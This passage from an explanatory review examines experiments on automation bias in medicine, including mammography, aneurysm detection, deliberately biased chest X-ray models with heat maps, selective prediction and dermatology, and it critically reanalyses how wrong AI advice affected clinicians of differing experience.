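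The effect of the box is also uncertain. Missed cancers fell from 33.0 percent without the box to 20.7 percent with it (p = 0.04), yet the four films with cancer never had a box, because the AI result for them was "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for films without one. But the session with boxes always came last, on the radiologists' fourth reading of the films, so practice could have produced the same improvement. On the healthy films, where the box outlined a nonexistent tumor, needless CT requests fell slightly, from 86.0 to 80.5 percent (p = 0.19).

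In a supplement, Bernstein and colleagues report that the radiologists' average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 on a five-point scale in all four sessions. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, found that physicians were less confident in the diagnoses they got wrong. Bernstein's session averages could easily hide some doubt about 12 of the 90 films.

### When experience protected readers

Researchers need unaided readings from people with different amounts of experience to tell whether experience helps people resist wrong advice or only makes them better at the task. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) collected such readings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the walls of arteries, once with a commercial AI program and once without. The errors were the program's own, but the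 team chose the scans so that half had at least one false alarm. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the team began with correct examples to build trust.

Without AI, residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63 percent of their readings of the places the program had wrongly marked, compared with 60 percent for board-certified radiologists and 63 percent for board-certified neuroradiologists. When they saw the false marks, the residents' figure fell to 23 percent and the radiologists' to 47 percent, while the neuroradiologists' stayed at 63 percent. Residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they read the same places unaided. Because the three groups did about equally well without AI, a difference in basic skill at these spots can't explain why the marks affected them so differently.

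With only three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn neuroradiologist could explain much of this result. The residents also benefited from the AI, finding all of the real aneurysms with it and 69 percent without it. Experience alone may not determine what a radiologist does in practice, since two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Bernstein and colleagues tried to create this kind of pressure.

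The neuroradiologists may have resisted the errors so well because they could check the AI's suggestions. The false alarms were loops in an artery, small branches, and funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins. Somebody who knows the anatomy can follow the vessel and see what the AI marked. A BI-RADS category is harder to check because two competent radiologists can assign the same finding different numbers. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when a clinician can easily verify its output by looking at the place it flagged.

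The breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues fits this explanation. Its 20 residents worked from written descriptions, not images. When early-stage residents were given a wrong risk estimate, their share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent. For descriptions of cancers, it fell from 92 to 48 percent. Advanced residents' share fell from 90.7 to 89.3 percent, a difference of one answer out of 75.

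Wrong advice barely affected these advanced residents, while radiologists with nearly 11 years of mammography experience did badly in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The written format probably explains much of the difference. A resident who has learned the BI-RADS rules can work out the category from a description, and a wildly wrong risk estimate will then look absurd. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. The early-stage residents may not have known the rules well enough to notice the errors. Even with correct estimates, they chose the right BI-RADS group only 57.3 percent of the time.

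When an AI misses a disease, there is no mark for an expert to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening program, who examined 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The team deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI, even though the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

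The missing marks may not explain the whole drop. In the same experiment, the median share of 14 healthy but wrongly marked mammograms that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. The readers may have been more reluctant to recall anybody in the second session, as Alberdi and colleagues' readers using CAD seem to have been.

The AI's scores may also explain why readers improved on healthy films. The program marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and two did with AI. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case the "false alarm" was closer to correct advice for them.

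## Hospital clinicians given a deliberately biased model

Clinicians who are not radiologists often act on chest X-rays. When a patient arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe, a hospitalist (a physician who specializes in inpatient care), nurse practitioner or physician assistant may have to choose a treatment based on the X-ray, history, examination and blood tests. The University of Michigan group that trained biased models ran two randomized experiments on this decision. In both, the group first measured how clinicians did without AI, so unlike Gaube and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues, it could estimate the harm done by wrong advice.

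The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so an AI can be right about one cause and wrong about another in the same patient. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, drugs that remove excess fluid for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

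### Building the bias

In the first experiment, published in 2023, 457 clinicians from 13 US states took an online survey of nine vignettes, or written cases. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely each of the three causes was, and the team scored each judgment separately. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, 418 clinicians finished all nine.

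The order was fixed, as The Hospitalist describes: two vignettes without AI, six with it, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In the six AI vignettes, a model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. Three of these vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. Participants did not know which was which. The team randomly assigned each clinician to one of three biases, which appear in the trial's registration, trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*:

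- a high score for pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older;
- a high score for heart failure whenever the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity;
- a high score for COPD whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The scores for the other two causes still came from the standard model.

These are exaggerated versions of a real fault. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, which is a pattern that accompanies a disease without being a sign of it. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior researchers, told the University of Michigan that a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women could learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

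All three biases pushed scores up, so the planted errors were false alarms. This fits the report in The Hospitalist that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. The trial therefore provides little evidence about omission errors. Some of the biased scores were presumably correct, since some people over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia.

### Heat maps that pointed at the wrong thing

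The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to show a model's reasoning clearly enough for clinicians to review it. The Michigan team tested whether this would protect patients. About half of the clinicians saw a heat map over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. The planted errors were high scores, so these clinicians saw heat maps with them too.

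The team created the biased pneumonia model by training a model to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heat map showed what such a model relies on. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the standard model highlighted part of a lung in a patient with pneumonia. The biased model highlighted areas outside the lungs and age-related features, such as bone density, in a patient without pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, the study's lead author, told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

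AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of diagnoses that clinicians got right in each condition:

| Vignettes | Correct diagnoses | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

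The loss from the biased model is almost four times the gain from the standard one, so a model that made errors like these in about a fifth of its predictions would have no net benefit.

Clinicians with heat maps did 2.3 points better on the biased vignettes than those without (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. This rules out the result regulators would have liked, in which clinicians see the misplaced heat map, reject the score and lose nothing, and makes it unlikely that heat maps recovered more than about two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss. But they could have recovered half of it, a worthwhile gain, or made it slightly worse. The team concluded that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", as quoted by Healthcare Dive, but it would be safer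 to say that any benefit was too small for this trial to detect.

Live Science and Healthcare Dive both reported that the heat maps improved accuracy further when the model was sound but did not significantly help when it was biased. This is inconsistent, because the heat maps added 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased one. Probably neither improvement should count as help. With the standard model, the intervals for the gains without heat maps (0.5 to 5.2 points) and with them (2.0 to 6.9 points) overlap for most of their length.

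The results show no sign that heat maps made the bad predictions more persuasive. If clinicians had trusted any prediction more when it came with a heat map, adding heat maps should have raised accuracy with the standard model and lowered it with the biased one.

The biased model reduced the accuracy of treatment decisions more than that of diagnoses. Live Science reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3 percent of the time alone and 55.1 percent of the time with the biased model, whether or not they saw heat maps. A clinician can think pneumonia unlikely and still give antibiotics to be safe, so a false alarm may change the prescription without changing the diagnosis. Something similar may have happened with the residents who recommended revascularization after a false ECG reading.

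### Why clinicians may have missed the bias

According to AuntMinnie, 66.7 percent of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6 percent had ever used a clinical decision support tool. Someone who has never heard of the problem has little reason to read a strange heat map as a sign of it. The researchers also suggested, according to Healthcare Dive, that clinicians may need practice with heat maps and that an image may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. A sentence stating that the model had relied mostly on the patient's age would have been much harder to overlook.

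Participants also had little chance to notice the pattern. Each saw three biased vignettes, and the scores for the other two causes in those vignettes were of normal quality. A hospitalist who saw the model rate pneumonia as likely in three elderly patients may have found that reasonable, because pneumonia is common in old age. The heat map was the better clue, but clinicians needed to know what a heat map represents and how untidy one normally looks. No radiologists took part. They might have noticed sooner that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia, although in most hospitals they wouldn't prescribe the antibiotics.

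Fatigue is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, even though the unaided vignettes always came first. The standard predictions appeared in the same block of six as the biased ones, and accuracy rose when clinicians saw the standard predictions.

How the team counted answers matters more, because the definition of accuracy on trials.co covers all three answers in each vignette, but the model was biased on only one. If the team applied that definition to the biased vignettes, two-thirds of the answers behind the 11.3-point drop came with ordinary advice. Assuming those answers improved by the usual 2.9 points, accuracy on the biased diagnosis must have fallen by about 40 points, since (−40 + 2.9 + 2.9) / 3 is about −11.4. If the team counted only the biased diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by just 11.3 points. The second experiment makes this narrower reading more plausible, because the team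 scored only predictions that the model tended to get wrong, and diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar 10 points.

The ninth vignette could show how far clinicians will follow good advice from a colleague, which gives a rough ceiling for what a very good AI might achieve. Because the colleague always gave the correct diagnosis and treatment, the vignette can't show whether clinicians would catch a colleague's mistake more readily than an AI's. Gaube and colleagues could test this by putting different labels on the same advice.

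### Withholding the bad predictions

If clinicians can't recognize a bad prediction even when a heat map highlights the wrong part of the body, one alternative is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and tells the user when it does.

Researchers have mostly tested selective prediction by simulation. They record what people and an AI each decide alone, and then calculate how the two would do together. If the AI withholds a share *w* of its predictions, the calculation is roughly

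$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - w) \times \text{accuracy on the shown predictions} + w \times \text{unaided accuracy}$$

The last term rests on the assumption that someone who has just read that the AI is withholding its opinion will behave as though there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine.

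This time the errors came from a real model. The team used the cases of 45 patients whom one hospital had treated for acute respiratory failure in 2017. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records, and their average rating determined which diagnoses counted as correct. The model made three predictions per patient, 135 in all. The team picked out 28 on which the model did very badly, averaging 10 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent on the other 107.

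Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. The next six came with AI predictions, and three of those six had at least one of the 28 bad predictions. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the survey replaced each bad prediction with the words "the model defers to you" and displayed the rest. Before starting the AI cases, these 134 had to choose the correct answer to a question about what the message meant. That answer was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

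About a fifth of the predictions in the AI cases came from the bad set, roughly the same proportion as among all 135, so the clinicians saw a model about as reliable as the real one. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, saw wrong suggestions in 30 percent of the later cases. The unaided baseline is also fair, because the team compared answers about the same 28 combinations of patient and disease in all three conditions. By a rough count, each condition has 450 to 500 of these answers.

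| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent disease diagnosed (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |
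| Disease missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI, but didn't reduce the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out. That share was 31 percent when clinicians worked alone, 41 percent when they were shown the bad predictions, and 42 percent when the predictions were withheld. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the worse mistake in acute respiratory failure, because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous in severe infections.

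The scoring may partly explain why the figure for unneeded treatment was as high as 40 percent among unaided clinicians. Starting antibiotics while waiting for test results, and stopping them if the tests are clear, may be good practice in a hospital, but a clinician who planned to do this was counted as wrong whenever the patient turned out not to have pneumonia.

### How firm the result is

The evidence that withholding causes undertreatment is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The team registered diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome before collecting data, and accuracy with withholding was 62 percent, almost the same as the 63 percent without AI. More diseases went undiagnosed (46 percent, against 39), but that increase was not statistically significant. The significant increase in false negatives was in treatment decisions, which the team put in the main text because treatments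 are what affect patients. That reason is sensible, but researchers register a main outcome in advance so that they can't decide later which result to feature.

The diagnostic figures point in the same direction. Compared with clinicians working alone, those who saw the message missed disease 7 percentage points more often and diagnosed disease that wasn't there 7 points less often. They seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose anything the AI had not diagnosed, much like the readers using CAD in Alberdi and colleagues' study. Such a shift barely changes overall accuracy, so it helps to count the two kinds of error separately.

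The gain in treatment accuracy from 50 to 55 percent is also uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition with the unaided baseline but did not report a test comparing the AI conditions with each other. Accuracy was significantly below the baseline when the bad predictions were shown but not when they were withheld, and this doesn't establish that the two conditions differ.

The 55 percent accuracy doesn't fit the error rates. A group that wrongly treats 41 percent of patients without a disease and fails to treat 42 percent of those with it must be right 58 or 59 percent of the time. The mismatch probably arises because the team estimated accuracy and each error rate with separate statistical models. Differences of three or four points in the table therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously.

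(The survey also had a sampling fault, which caused some clinicians to see the same patient first without AI and later with it. Leaving out the repeats did not change the results.)

### Why a withheld prediction is not the same as no AI

Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model would have wrongly rated pneumonia as unlikely. A clinician without AI has to consider heart failure, pneumonia and COPD unaided. A clinician with selective prediction sees a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD, and a message in place of the pneumonia score. Because the high score already offers an explanation for the breathlessness, the clinician may be tempted to treat only the heart failure.

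Jabbour and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Clinicians may take the message to mean that the AI found nothing, even though they had confirmed in a multiple-choice question that it doesn't mean this. The question had only three options, so passing it doesn't require much understanding. Alternatively, the displayed diagnoses may come to mind more easily than the missing one, a tendency psychologists call availability bias.

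Clinicians might also have had a fairly good reason for leaning toward "no". A model that can recognize an obvious pneumonia would normally give it a high score, so a clinician who sees no score might infer that any pneumonia is at least not obvious. That inference is reasonable if the AI withholds predictions when it is uncertain. It was a mistake in this experiment because the team withheld the predictions that were wrong, including any that were confidently wrong.

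The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of clinicians who saw the same two scores from a tool that never covered the third disease. If such a group had undertreated just as often, the cause would be the displayed scores, not the message. Earlier work on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, found that withholding predictions did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. But in that task the AI showed either its whole answer or none, so people never had a partial answer to rely on.

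Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld something (an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17). Both averages are surprisingly low. If 1 meant "not at all difficult", as the paper indicates, clinicians thought these cases were easy while getting nearly four in ten of the treatment decisions wrong. Clinicians this confident may not see a message leaving the decision to them as a reason to slow down.

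Selective prediction still looks better than showing every prediction. On the 107 predictions that the model mostly got right, treatment accuracy rose from 76 percent without AI to 81 percent for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83 percent for those with selective prediction. When the good and bad predictions are weighted by their number, showing every prediction raised treatment accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points overall, and selective prediction raised it by about 4.

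A hospital shouldn't expect to get those 4 points. The team used the right answers to decide which predictions to withhold, so that only about one in nine of the withheld predictions was correct. A real system has to decide without the right answers, usually based on the model's confidence, so it will show some wrong predictions and withhold some correct ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that classify clinical conditions from several kinds of patient data, and found that selective prediction fails on this task in a way that common summary statistics can hide.

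### Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Jabbour and colleagues also compared 191 physicians with 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on the 28 bad predictions:

| | No AI | Shown | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, treatment | 62 | 52 | 54 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, treatment | 66 | 48 | 61 |
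| Physicians, diagnosis | 64 | 58 | 62 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, diagnosis | 68 | 45 | 59 |

Bad predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 6 points among physicians and 23 among the other two groups. Without AI, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had done at least as well as the physicians, so weaker skill on these cases can't explain their larger drop. The residents in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment showed the same pattern.

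The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who typically work under a physician's supervision, may be less confident in their own judgment or more used to accepting someone else's diagnosis. If so, withholding bad predictions should help them most. Their treatment accuracy did recover 13 of the 18 points it had lost, while physicians' accuracy recovered only 2 of 10. But the rates at which the two groups failed to give needed treatment were 10 and 11 points higher than without AI.

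Only 35 nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw the bad predictions and 31 did not, and the team did not test the differences for significance because the study was too small. Only 14 of the 66 were nurse practitioners, so the results are mostly about physician assistants. Almost all the physicians were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and only six were residents or fellows, so the comparison doesn't show how a doctor early in training would do.

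### Clinicians who had used such tools before

The paper also divides participants into 78 "AI-experienced" and 181 "AI-naive" clinicians. When they saw the bad predictions, treatment accuracy fell by 9 points in the experienced group and 12 in the naive group. When the AI withheld those predictions, the experienced group returned to its baseline accuracy of 61 percent, while the naive group regained only 3 of the 12 points it had lost. Failures to give needed treatment were 2 points above baseline in the experienced group and 13 points above in the naive group.

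The survey question used to label clinicians as "AI-experienced" did not mention AI. The question was whether participants had "interacted with a clinical decision support tool" in their practice, which can include an ordinary drug alert like those in the prescribing experiment. Some of the "AI-experienced" clinicians may never have used an AI, and some of the others may have used one without thinking of it as decision support. The labels are therefore weak evidence about whether experience with AI teaches people what a withheld prediction means, and so about whether hospitals could train their staff to understand it.

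The experienced clinicians were also older than the other group (median age 38 versus 34), more often men (59 percent versus 38) and more often physicians (83 percent versus 69). Being a physician is unlikely to explain the result, since physicians as a whole recovered less than non-physicians when the AI withheld its bad predictions. Age might explain it, or some habit that goes with choosing to use such tools. It could also be chance, since only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the group with selective prediction.

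## Doctors diagnosing skin disease with a wrong AI

In Jabbour and colleagues' hospital experiment, bad predictions seemed to mislead nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than physicians, but the groups were too small to be sure. Two experiments on skin disease also compared people with different amounts of training, and their results appear to conflict. In the first, wrong AI advice misled clinicians at every level, including experienced dermatologists. In the second, primary care physicians seemed to resist it. It would be odd if generalists were harder to mislead than specialists, and much of the conflict comes from how the second experiment measured harm.

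### Switching the AI's probabilities

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven types, including melanoma, moles and several harmless growths. It was right on 80.3 percent of test images. The team then recruited 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose images taken with a dermatoscope, a handheld skin magnifier. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They diagnosed each image first on their own and then with help. Seeing a probability for each of the seven diagnoses helped most, raising accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent.

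The researchers tested wrong advice in a follow-up in early 2020. In a post titled *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, they credit the journal's reviewers and editor with suggestions that led them to add scenarios such as a "rogue" AI. In the follow-up, 155 people diagnosed images in batches of 17, and the team altered the AI's output for two images in each batch. If the AI had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, the team switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest instead. For example, a mole that the AI had rated 90 percent likely to be a mole might appear as 90 percent likely to be a growth of blood vessels.

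The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the switched ones. Participants had first diagnosed the same images alone, so the 6.3-point drop measures harm from the switched probabilities. Because this figure is a median, half of the participants lost less, or nothing, and the others may have lost much more. With only two altered images per batch, a single changed answer moved a person's score for that batch by 50 points.

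Tschandl and colleagues concluded that faulty AI can mislead "the entire spectrum of clinicians, including experts". The evidence about experts is weak. The article charts the losses in accuracy for five experience groups but doesn't give the numbers, and the group with more than ten years of dermatoscope experience had only 14 people. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misled participants overall, but it doesn't establish whether experts were misled as much as beginners.

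The switched predictions also differed from real mistakes in two ways, which may partly cancel out. A diagnosis picked at random will often look absurd, so it should be easier to reject than a real network's error. But the wrong diagnosis was shown with the high probability of a correct one, whereas real networks usually give their wrong answers lower probabilities. In the main experiment, participants changed their minds more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. When the AI's top diagnosis differed from theirs, they mostly kept their own only if the AI had ranked it second or third.

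The main experiment has better data on expertise, although its advice was mostly good. The most experienced participants changed their first diagnosis 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for the least experienced. The team treated a faster-than-usual answer as a sign of confidence. Experts who disagreed with the AI still switched to its diagnosis 29.8 percent of the time when they had answered quickly, and 53.9 percent of the time when they had answered slowly.

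Experts also gain less from good advice. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan and colleagues, 2025), 41 clinicians used a newer model to sort lesions into a similar set of seven categories. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points among the least competent clinicians, 12 among the middle group and 6 among the most competent. Experts may follow the AI less, or they may make fewer mistakes for it to correct.

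### Physicians, students and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years in practice, and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the preprint under a new title on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The published results that Columbia DBMI quotes match the preprint's detailed figures.

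Each participant saw photographs of 12 patients' skin and typed up to three diagnoses for each, in order of preference. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions:

- atopic dermatitis, the most common kind of eczema;
- pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash;
- Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks;
- cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that appears in the skin.

The AI was always right on eight of these ten photographs and wrong on two. Two more photographs showed less central conditions, and the AI got an average of 1.5 of them right. All the errors were the model's own, but the team chose the photographs to reach an overall accuracy of about 79 percent. The model's accuracy on its test images was much lower, averaging 47.8 percent across the four main conditions and 14.1 percent across the 30 less central ones. The physicians therefore had better reason to trust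 the AI than if the team had picked photographs at random.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The table shows how much each display raised the physicians' accuracy, counting only their first-choice diagnosis and including both good and bad advice.

| Display | What the physician saw | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The AI's diagnosis and its confidence | 25.8 points |
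| Heat map | The same, with the areas that influenced the AI colored | 21.6 points |
| Similar images | The same, with three past cases of that diagnosis | 21.0 points |
| Text | The same, with a short written list of reasons | 17.7 points |

The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could analyze images. The team gave it the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for visible features that supported the diagnosis. GPT-4V was therefore justifying a diagnosis already made, and its text contained no information about how the other model had reached it.

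The stated diagnosis seems to account for most of the AI's effect on participants. Tschandl and colleagues also showed participants similar past images, four for each of the seven possible diagnoses, without indicating which diagnosis the AI favored. Participants took about 16 seconds to use that display, compared with about 5 for the probabilities, and it did not improve their accuracy.

The team also randomly assigned participants to make their first judgment either before or after seeing the advice. Those who saw the advice first later reviewed their answers with it hidden. The four displays and two orders made eight groups of about 19 physicians each.

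The physicians' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points, whichever display they saw, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a separate and easier test, 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from moles. Their accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the AI gave only a wrong answer, and by 21.1 points when it also gave written reasons.

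The researchers interpreted this as resistance. Lead author Orson Xu argued that clinicians catch bad explanations because they start from their own diagnosis and compare the AI's answer with what they know (Adam Zewe, 2026, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). But in this experiment, the physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong in almost nine out of ten cases.

The preprint's supplement appears to give a different account, in which the physicians' performance dropped when the AI was wrong. It cites an effect of −34.9 points, but that number compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it mostly reflects how much the physicians gained when the AI was right.

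It is unclear which display worked best for physicians. Zewe reports that they performed best with the answer alone, but its 8.1-point lead over text could be chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favor of the answer alone to 4.4 points in favor of text. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw text did an estimated 2.8 points better than those who saw only the answer, but the interval included differences of roughly 10 points in either direction.

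Text did appear to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

### Little accuracy to lose

A group that gets 11.5 percent of answers right can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if everyone in it copies every mistake the AI makes. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

The finding that physicians resisted the AI's errors whatever the display depends on what happened to a small number of correct initial answers. Only the judgment-first physicians, about half of the 153, answered before seeing the AI. Each saw two wrong predictions on the main conditions, so together they gave about 150 initial answers on cases the AI got wrong. If those photographs were as hard as the rest, about 18 of these answers were correct, or four or five for each display.

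The physicians' accuracy was probably so low because the task was hard. They couldn't ask about patient history, such as itching or a tick bite, and they had to name the disease themselves. The team had also chosen the four main conditions because earlier research found that physicians diagnosed them less accurately on dark skin.

It is fairer to ask what share of their correct answers people lose. The lay people were right 69.7 percent of the time without AI, so a loss of 14.6 points is about 21 percent of their correct answers, and 21.1 points is about 30 percent. (This assumes that they did about as well as usual on the photographs the AI got wrong.)

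In other experiments, the doctors were more accurate before seeing the AI's advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), Micocci, Borsci and colleagues showed 50 general practitioners in Britain ten skin lesions, with patient details and advice from a fictitious AI. The doctors answered before and after seeing the advice. The advice was wrong for two lesions, calling a harmless one malignant and a malignant one harmless. After the doctors saw it, correct diagnoses of these two fell from 46 to 22 percent, and correct decisions about what to do next fell from 54 to 25 percent.

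In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), 12 board-certified dermatologists sorted images into melanomas and moles, first alone and then with a real AI. When a dermatologist had been right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39 percent of the time.

The last column of this table shows how many points Xu and colleagues' physicians would have lost if they had given up the same share of their correct answers:

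| Group | Share of correct answers lost | Equivalent loss from 11.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people shown the answer only | 21% | 2.4 points |
| Lay people shown text | 30% | 3.5 points |
| Dermatologists | 39% | 4.5 points |
| General practitioners | 52% | 6.0 points |

(The dermatologists' figure counts only switches from right to wrong. The others are net losses, so they also include any switches from wrong to right.)

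If the physicians had deferred to the AI as much as the lay people did, they would have lost about 3 points. The observed change was at most 2.1 points, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the two, since only about 18 correct answers could be overturned. It is somewhat better evidence against a loss as severe as the general practitioners', which would have overturned about nine of those 18.

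The general practitioners' result depends on only two lesions, which the team chose and modified for the purpose, and the participants knew that no real AI was involved. They might have been more careful with a real patient. Still, much like Xu and colleagues' physicians, they were generalists with little dermatology experience, and they did not resist the errors. Those who regularly used a dermatoscope were better at rejecting the wrong advice, which suggests that knowledge of skin disease protects doctors to some extent.

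### Measuring deference despite the floor

A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI without becoming less accurate. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis before and after seeing its advice. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti made a similar comparison in their ECG experiment.

Suppose physicians give 100 answers on photographs that the AI gets wrong. At first 12 are right, 10 happen to match the AI's mistake, and 78 are wrong in some other way. After seeing the AI, the physicians abandon 2 of their right answers and 39 of the 78 others in favor of the AI's diagnosis. The numbers are invented, but they show how much an accuracy score can miss:

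| Answer | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 10 |
| Same mistake as the AI | 10 | 51 |
| Another mistake | 78 | 39 |

Accuracy falls by only 2 points, about as much as the largest change in Xu and colleagues' experiment, yet the physicians have adopted the AI's mistake 41 times. These changes could matter to patients even when the first diagnosis was also wrong. If a patient has lymphoma, a physician who switches from suspecting another cancer to diagnosing eczema may no longer order a biopsy. The physicians in the experiment also said whether they would refer each patient or request a biopsy, but the preprint's main results don't include those answers.

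The physicians' response to good advice gives some reason to suspect that they also adopted bad advice. Their list of three diagnoses included the correct one for 16.1 percent of photographs without AI and about 60 percent with it, so they must often have added a diagnosis from the AI that they could not have made themselves. If they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, they would have added many of the bad ones too.

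The physicians may have been able to tell when the AI was wrong, however, because recognizing a disease is easier than naming it. A physician who can't think of "pityriasis rosea" may remember what it looks like once the AI suggests it, and may also see that a wrong suggestion doesn't fit. That would be real resistance to wrong advice, and counting how often the physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong ones would help to show whether it happened. The team recorded every diagnosis the physicians typed, so the existing data should be enough for this count.

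Physicians could also hedge because they listed three diagnoses. AI raised the share of correct first choices by 21.5 points but the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis by 43.5, so physicians often put the AI's suggestion second or third. They could have done the same with its wrong suggestions without lowering either score much.

Xu and colleagues measured deference differently, calling participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Medical students were 6.7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential, after adjustment for other characteristics. The preprint also describes the students as relying more on the AI whether or not it was right, but shows their accuracy with each display mainly in charts.

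This measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 percent chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would have about a 78 percent chance (0.885 × 0.885) of misdiagnosing both photographs that came with wrong advice. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential. Students may have counted as deferential more often simply because they knew less. The analysis adjusted for how much participants said they knew about skin disease, but not for how accurate they were without AI.

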